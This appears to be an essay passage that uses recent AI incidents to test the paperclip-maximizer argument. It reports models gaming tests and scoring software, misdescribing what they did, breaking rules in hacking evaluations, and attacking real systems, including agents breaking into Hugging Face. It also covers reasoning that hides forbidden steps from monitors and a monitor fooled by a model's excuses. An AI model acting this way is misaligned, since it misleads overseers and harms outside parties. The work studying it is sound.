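Dario Amodei's view that models mostly take on characters from human writing fits the goblins fairly well, because plenty of playful people write about goblins. It fits the calculator less well, because the model is unlikely to have copied that habit from a character in its training data. Hardly anyone adds 1 and 1 before answering an unrelated question.

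### Are the goblins a kind of paperclip?

The goblins can be read as a harmless version of the paperclips. OpenAI rewarded one thing, and the model learned something else that tended to accompany it, which then appeared where nobody wanted it. This required neither superintelligence nor a plan by the model. On this reading, critics who say the paperclip story needs an implausibly intelligent, scheming AI have overlooked an ordinary process that already happens in training.

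The goblins could reach a new model through the examples developers used to train it, without any model choosing its successor. The argument therefore also avoids one technical objection to the story, which is that a machine wanting to take over might hesitate to build a more powerful successor. It would have the same trouble controlling the successor as we would have controlling it.

This is a good argument about where an unwanted goal might come from. It fits Yudkowsky's later explanation that he was worried about goals nobody chose, rather than careless orders. It also weakens Steven Pinker's reply that nobody would build a machine only to make paperclips, since a chatbot ended up talking about goblins without anyone setting out to build one that did.

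But a paperclip maximizer is deadly because it works out that taking over the Earth would lead to more paperclips, not because it makes them out of habit in the wrong places. OpenAI's account of the goblins describes nothing like that calculation.

OpenAI's models put goblins into metaphors but otherwise did their tasks. A model whose final goal was to mention goblins as often as possible would steer conversations about tax returns toward folklore, urge users to switch to the Nerdy personality, and avoid the word whenever it thought OpenAI's staff were counting. It might even try to get more of its own answers into its successor's training data. OpenAI reports nothing like this.

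People have verbal habits like this too. Someone who says "basically" in every other sentence doesn't have a goal of making the word more common, and wouldn't go out of their way to say it. The calculator habit looks a little more purposeful, because it gave a false impression of what the model had done. But a model that wanted above all to do arithmetic would have had no reason to do it in only 5% of queries.

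The goblin habit can be called a preference in a weak sense, because the model became more likely to choose the version of a point that had a goblin in it. Greater capability alone didn't remove this preference, since GPT-5.5 still had it. This is only slight evidence against Lumpenspace's forecast that advanced machines won't keep thin goals, because GPT-5.5 had fresh examples to learn the habit from and hadn't decided to keep it after careful thought.

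The goblins were also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can search for a word. Training might just as easily make a model slightly overconfident or too likely to use one way of solving problems, and these habits would be much harder to spot. The calculator is a real example of a less visible habit, because the model used it silently. This doesn't show that such habits are common, and we don't know how many have gone unnoticed.

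### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This alone should have cut mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses by about two thirds, even if the underlying model hadn't changed. The company also removed the reward that favored these mentions and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore added an instruction telling the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI also published a command that removed the instruction, for users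 who wanted the goblins back.

The instruction could help only if the model could already tell when a goblin was relevant, and OpenAI evidently expected that it could. If so, the model was intelligent enough to see that most of its goblins were out of place, but it needed something to make that knowledge affect what it wrote. A sentence from its developers could do this because the model had learned to follow instructions. A paperclip maximizer would understand an equally clear sentence about paperclips, but it would obey only if that led to more of them.

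The episode partly supports Pinker's confidence in engineers, who investigated the fault and changed how they trained their models. But they found both habits in models that the public was already using. Conventional safety tests check for dangers that somebody has thought of, and few people would think to check whether a model adds 1 and 1 before answering an unrelated question.

OpenAI has a method that might catch such habits earlier. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. Software then searches the new answers for misbehavior, including kinds nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in all, and concluded that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the habit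 was fairly common.

The method also makes it harder for a model to behave well just because it recognizes a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled nearly all of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about the same share of the simulated ones.

It is harder to predict how common a habit will be. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.4 would use the calculator trick in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the true rate was about 21 times as high. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

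Rare failures are a more stubborn problem. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing this at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the developers would probably miss it. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, they could expect it to happen about 100 times.

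## AI agents that recognise a shortcut as unwanted and take it

About ten years ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. It had no idea what a race was, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted something else. Today's language models do know such things, so researchers can test whether a model that understands what people want will do it. Steven Pinker's argument that a brilliant machine would not misread its orders is reassuring only if understanding the orders leads the machine to follow them. Most of the evidence comes from reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score.

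### Asking o3 about its own plan

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on tests of programming and AI research. In one test, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a program that did a calculation very fast. o3's program instead found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

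On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so some of its cheating may have been honest misunderstanding. Even the ten "no" answers are imperfect evidence, because METR asked the question after o3 had made its plan, and o3 may have recognised the shortcut as unwanted only when asked.

METR also tested whether instructions given beforehand would stop o3 from cheating. It added four different instructions to one task and ran the model 20 times with each. Three of them asked o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. The fourth presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell this story was contrived, but o3 can't have missed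 a plain request not to cheat.

The cheating was rare where it was difficult. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on a large set of tasks called HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common, which works out at

0.7% × 43 ≈ 30%

On RE-Bench the model could often read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to fool and may have prompted the model to try. METR had paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in this way. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

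o3 gained nothing from a high score, since METR's tests didn't reward or retrain it. It had presumably learned in training that such shortcuts pay, much as OpenAI's later models learned to mention goblins. But fooling an unfamiliar scoring program takes more planning than mentioning a goblin, and o3 could invent a new trick for each one. This looks much more like pursuing a goal, even if the goal was only a high score on the task in front of it.

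### Noticing a rule and breaking it

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, looked for cheating in five newer models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, each model had to hack into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers. The rules limited which systems it could attack and how. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task. It used another language model to search the records for cheating.

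According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and all five cheated. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 runs or 14.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% of runs. These are minimum figures, because the monitoring software could have missed some cases.

When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often admitted to the action but described it as allowed, which AISI says could be genuine misunderstanding. It could also be dishonesty, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

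The reasoning that models write as they work is better evidence, because it comes before the action, but it is often missing. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason at length, wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases in which it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol did write some, but in 40% of cases it contained no sign of the forbidden action. AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its reasoning whether a step would be cheating and then took it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether a method would break the rules, then chose another that was also forbidden.

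*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety that plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work, provides a starker example. In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checking software had rejected seven designs, the model went looking for a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file because using someone else's work would misrepresent its capabilities, and that it would do its own work instead, but its next action was to read the file.

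The model recognised what it should do, but this had too little influence on what it did. Its behaviour is hard to explain as a misreading of the order, since it had just stated the order correctly. A secret goal also seems unlikely, because a machine hiding its goal would hardly write down its objection to the shortcut first.

### Reasoning toward a convenient answer

Some cases fall between misunderstanding a task and knowingly taking an unwanted shortcut. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems while taking hacking tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

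Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This supports Pinker, because the model behaved better once it understood more.

Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed pieces of this evidence to fresh copies of the same model, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When the replays made the truth clearer, Mythos 5 admitted that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

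Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. Pinker's argument assumes that intelligence supplies understanding, which then guides action. Here the goal of finishing the task seems to have affected what the model understood. A more intelligent model might be better at inventing convincing excuses as well as at spotting bad ones. Anthropic found that even one of its automatic monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the target was simulated.

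The excuses also suggest that the model was somewhat reluctant to take the shortcut. A paperclip maximizer would have no such reluctance, so it wouldn't need to tell itself that a city was simulated before dismantling it.

### Alexander's defense of the paperclip story

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test they were taking. Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the attack vindicates the paperclip story.

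Alexander says the paperclip maximizer story had become a "whipping boy" among people who work on AI safety. Language models seemed to have made it obsolete, because they learn to imitate human writing, and a model that imitates a nice person will be nice. Alexander thinks this was true only of early models. Companies wanted AIs that could complete long tasks, so they began to reward models for succeeding at coding, hacking and games. He argues that this training gives models goals based on success, such as completing the current task and gaining abilities that help them succeed in general. OpenAI's agents then pursued success in a way nobody intended.

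Some people played down the attack by pointing out that the AI was only doing what it was told. Alexander replies that the same is true of the AI in the paperclip story. OpenAI presumably never told its agents not to hack into other companies, just as nobody in the story tells the AI not to use people as raw material.

He also lists the facts that make the incident less alarming:

- The test was about hacking, which naturally suggests the idea of hacking.
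- OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the agents could do this kind of work.
- According to some experts, OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly.
- Hugging Face used a different AI to work out what had happened, so one could call the episode a success for AI in defense.

The first two matter a good deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month after Alexander's post, reports a later experiment that measured how often a model attacked the computer systems around it during the same test. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. The test was also extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly, and had little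 training in giving up, kept trying riskier things.

Alexander couldn't say whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong, but he pointed to a Claude model that had come across the answers to a test. A tool Anthropic was using to translate the model's internal activity into words showed it planning to hide what it had done. The evidence in OpenAI's report is more direct. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then reasoned that it still needed the solution. Others decided that the group's actions were clearly unethical and refused to take part.

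Alexander is right that at least some of the agents understood the limits and ignored them. Parts of OpenAI's account also fit the paperclip story well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the whole group, which resembles instrumental convergence. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. They went on for days without improving their scores, rather like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips.

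The refusals fit the paperclip maximizer less well. Copies of a maximizer would all want paperclips, but these agents disagreed about whether to proceed, and a few sabotaged the others to protect private data. Error-incoherence measures this kind of inconsistency between attempts. The agents wanted to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted anything lasting. Alexander accepts that real misalignment will be more complicated than the paperclip version. His argument is strongest as a reply to people who thought that a model trained on human writing couldn't pursue a goal ruthlessly.

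### The most and least honest models

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its own measurements of how often AI models cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

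In these figures, capable models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than half the time, so a defender of the paperclip story can argue that understanding what users want isn't enough to make a model honest. A critic can point out that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, hardly ever cheats, when it should be among the worst if competence naturally led to ruthlessness.

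Both are right, and both are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The low figure is evidence against the view that more powerful models are bound to cheat more. But it gives little support to Ted Chiang's insight objection, because OpenAI stepped up its training against cheating after the Hugging Face incident, and that is a more likely explanation than a sudden gain in insight. AISI also found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

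It also depends on the test. Three of the models appear in both Gray Swan's results and those of Phan and colleagues:

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 does well on both, while the other two swap ranks. Opus 5.5 averaged 11% on CheatBench, but its results varied widely between tasks. It never cheated at creative writing or board games, but in 62% of the mathematics tasks it tried to look up a proof that it was supposed to find on its own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one that came first in Gray Swan's tests, averaged 47% on CheatBench. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, although GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less often than GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests.

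Phan and colleagues also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than several current ones. The older models discovered fewer of the planted opportunities and took fewer of those they discovered. Newer models didn't cheat more on every task, though. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the creative writing tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. A reminder such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating more than it had with o3, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

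A low rate may also be less comforting than it looks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent has 100 such opportunities and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

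METR also warned in 2025 that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra got its score this way, but the score alone can't rule it out.

### Copying a teammate

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents in which teammates' behavior strongly affected whether an agent cheated. We wouldn't expect that if agents cheated because they had a fixed goal of passing tests. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

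Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, where an automatic check marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A defender of fixed goals could reasonably reply that an agent whose main goal was to have its work accepted would also change its behavior when it learned that cheating works. A paperclip maximizer would likewise change its plans if it learned of a new source of iron. One of Vaid's results supports this reply. When he told single agents that the check would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it.

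Other results are harder to explain in this way. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, with no marks in the record, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, only 12 did, and after a second warning only 2. The agents had known the rule from the start, and the warnings didn't make cheating less likely to pass the test, so the warnings seem to have changed the agents' idea of how to behave in this team. Warnings worked much less well after the check had accepted a cheat, and 82% of warned agents then cheated.

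The influence of seeing an accepted cheat also faded quickly once a fresh agent took over. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A machine with a fixed goal would have tried much harder to pass that goal on.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. So the tendency to copy others' cheating also varies between models, and training may be able to remove it.

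Agents that copy each other can still do a lot of damage without sharing a fixed goal. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and carried on.
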